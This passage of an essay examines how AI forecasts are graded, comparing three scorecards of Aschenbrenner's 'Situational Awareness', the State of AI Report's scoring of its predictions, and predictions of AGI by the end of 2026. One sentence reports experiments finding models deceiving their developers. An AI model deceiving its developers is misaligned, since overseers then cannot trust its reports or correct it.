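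Commenters also corrected the list. Taylor had given one prediction a deadline of 2035 because it described a century of progress in a decade. A reader pointed out that the decade would begin only when AI became powerful enough, not in 2025, and she replaced the quotation with another. Another forecaster mentioned that he had given his prediction a probability of about 75%, which was missing from his entry. Such corrections are much easier to get while the people quoted are still reading than fifty years later.

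### Three verdicts on one essay

When several people grade the same text, we can see how much the result depends on the grader. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicts AGI by 2027, enormous investment in computing and a US government project to build AGI. At least three people graded it in 2026.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) relied on the language model Claude for the substantive analysis, done in March, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) followed in June and stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) used evidence up to 21 May.

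| Prediction | Harris | Edison | Dubach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge investment in infrastructure | Ahead of schedule | On track, exceeded | Mostly right or on track |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open | Open |
| US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Behind, but not yet due | Open | Unfulfilled so far |
| Open-source models fall behind | Wrong | Wrong | No separate verdict |
| Chinese espionage | Right | No separate verdict | China caught up by other means |

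The three agree fairly well where they grade the same claim, perhaps partly because they aren't independent. Edison was inspired by Harris's post, and Claude helped research and draft Edison's scorecard too.

The graders disagree more about what the essay got most wrong. Harris at first called AI revenue the clearest miss, since Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure Claude found was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially as it was still March, and Harris softened the wording within ten minutes. Edison thought the clearest miss was the prediction that open-source models would fade. Dubach thought Aschenbrenner's optimism about making AI safe had probably aged worst, because later experiments found models deceiving their developers. Harris gave Aschenbrenner credit on safety, but for a different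 claim, that AI companies were badly prepared.

Edison's verdict on open source depends on how the prediction is read. The narrow claim, that the very best models would stay proprietary, was still true, since the best open models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. Edison graded a broader claim, that secrecy would give the United States a lasting advantage, because Aschenbrenner's policy proposals depend on it.

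The graders also had to decide what counted as a prediction. Aschenbrenner warned against building AI infrastructure in the Gulf states and asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. The US government later approved large chip exports to the region. Harris and Dubach both credited him with seeing the Gulf's importance, though governments had done what he advised against. On espionage, Harris's reply, written by Claude, cited a man convicted of stealing Google's chip secrets. Dubach argued that Chinese companies had caught up mainly by reading papers and working out other companies' methods, not by stealing models as Aschenbrenner had expected. Both claims can be true, and a grader could use either to grade the same prediction.

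### Forecasts written for grading

Forecasters can prevent some of these arguments by deciding beforehand what would count as a correct prediction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each should name an event or threshold that readers can check. The next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses with a short justification, and the authors say they never edit the original wording.

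Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial had the right direction but failed a condition, for example because a different company did what was predicted. The overall score is 57%, which counts each partial as half a hit. It would be 48% with no credit for partials and 67% with full credit.

How partials are counted matters even more for individual years. The 2025 predictions included two hits, five partials and three misses, so they score 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether a partial counts as zero, half or one. The authors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. They publish the reason for every verdict, so a reader who thinks they were generous can regrade the predictions.

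Many of their misses were predictions made too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an open part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. They think such predictions should count as misses under a one-year deadline, which is right for their purpose, but someone deciding whether to prepare for the event might still have found the prediction useful.

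The authors also did better on AI companies' products and behaviour than on geopolitics or investment. In a July 2026 analysis using their half-credit rule, they scored 75% on the first category and 38% on each of the other two. But those two categories have only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score to 63%.

Even these carefully worded predictions have no probabilities. The authors say that most of them are about unlikely events and that predicting "nothing unusual" would score well. That is a good reason not to compare their 57% with a coin flip, but it leaves readers without the baseline that Muehlhauser wanted.

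### AGI by the end of 2026

There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and the dates of some predictions are about to pass. Taylor's list for 2026 includes these four, all made in 2025.

| Speaker | What should exist by the end of 2026 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | "For sure" |
| David Patterson | AGI, "capable of doing all jobs" | "Zero chance" that it won't |
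| Victor Taelin | AGI | "More likely than not" |
| Emad Mostaque | AI that does any job on a screen better, faster and cheaper | "Probably" |

To grade Taelin's prediction, someone has to decide whether AGI exists, and experts disagree. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about 22% of 103 researchers said it already does. Those researchers would have to mark the prediction as right, while most of the others would mark it as wrong unless something changes before the new year.

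Everyone who graded Aschenbrenner's essay treated AGI as still to come. In June, Edison thought autonomous research from start to finish was still missing. Hinton's and Amodei's September warnings don't settle whether AGI has arrived, because both were about something more advanced or more dangerous than AGI.

According to AIMultiple's list, Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI will have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026. As worded, his prediction comes true if he calls a system AGI by that date, even if other researchers disagree.

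The speakers' own definitions can help, but they differ so much that one system could make some speakers right and others wrong. In 2024 Taelin, a programmer, defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) as well as he could. If he still meant this, a program that did nothing else could fulfil his prediction. Patterson's AGI has to do all jobs, so he would be wrong if even one job remained that only people could do. Mostaque left out physical work, but his AI also has to be cheaper. Taylor graded an earlier prediction by Musk, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, as "mostly false". She noted that such claims are hard to evaluate because a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another.

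The grade also depends on confidence. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of the year, Patterson, who gave "zero chance" of that, gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. Taelin's "more likely than not" could have meant 51%, which would score only 0.26. Marking both predictions as wrong hides most of this difference.

Verdicts may also change after the deadline. If researchers decide in 2028 that a system from 2026 was AGI, a prediction marked wrong in January 2027 will have been right. The reverse could happen if systems that seem general now turn out to fail at ordinary work. Graders can limit confusion by stating the definition they used and the date of the verdict. Taylor thinks that the term "AGI" is becoming less useful, and that predictions therefore need concrete tests.

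Some people in her list found ways around the problem. Michael Druggan, for instance, has a $1,000 bet about whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematics by the end of 2030. "Interesting" is as vague as "AGI", but both sides agreed in advance that a person known online as littmath would decide. Muehlhauser notes that appointing a judge can make almost any vague forecast gradable, though often at a prohibitive cost.

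The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. A grader can check this without deciding whether the company is right. But Roose added that people would really be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence. To grade that part of his prediction, the grader has to decide whether AGI has arrived.
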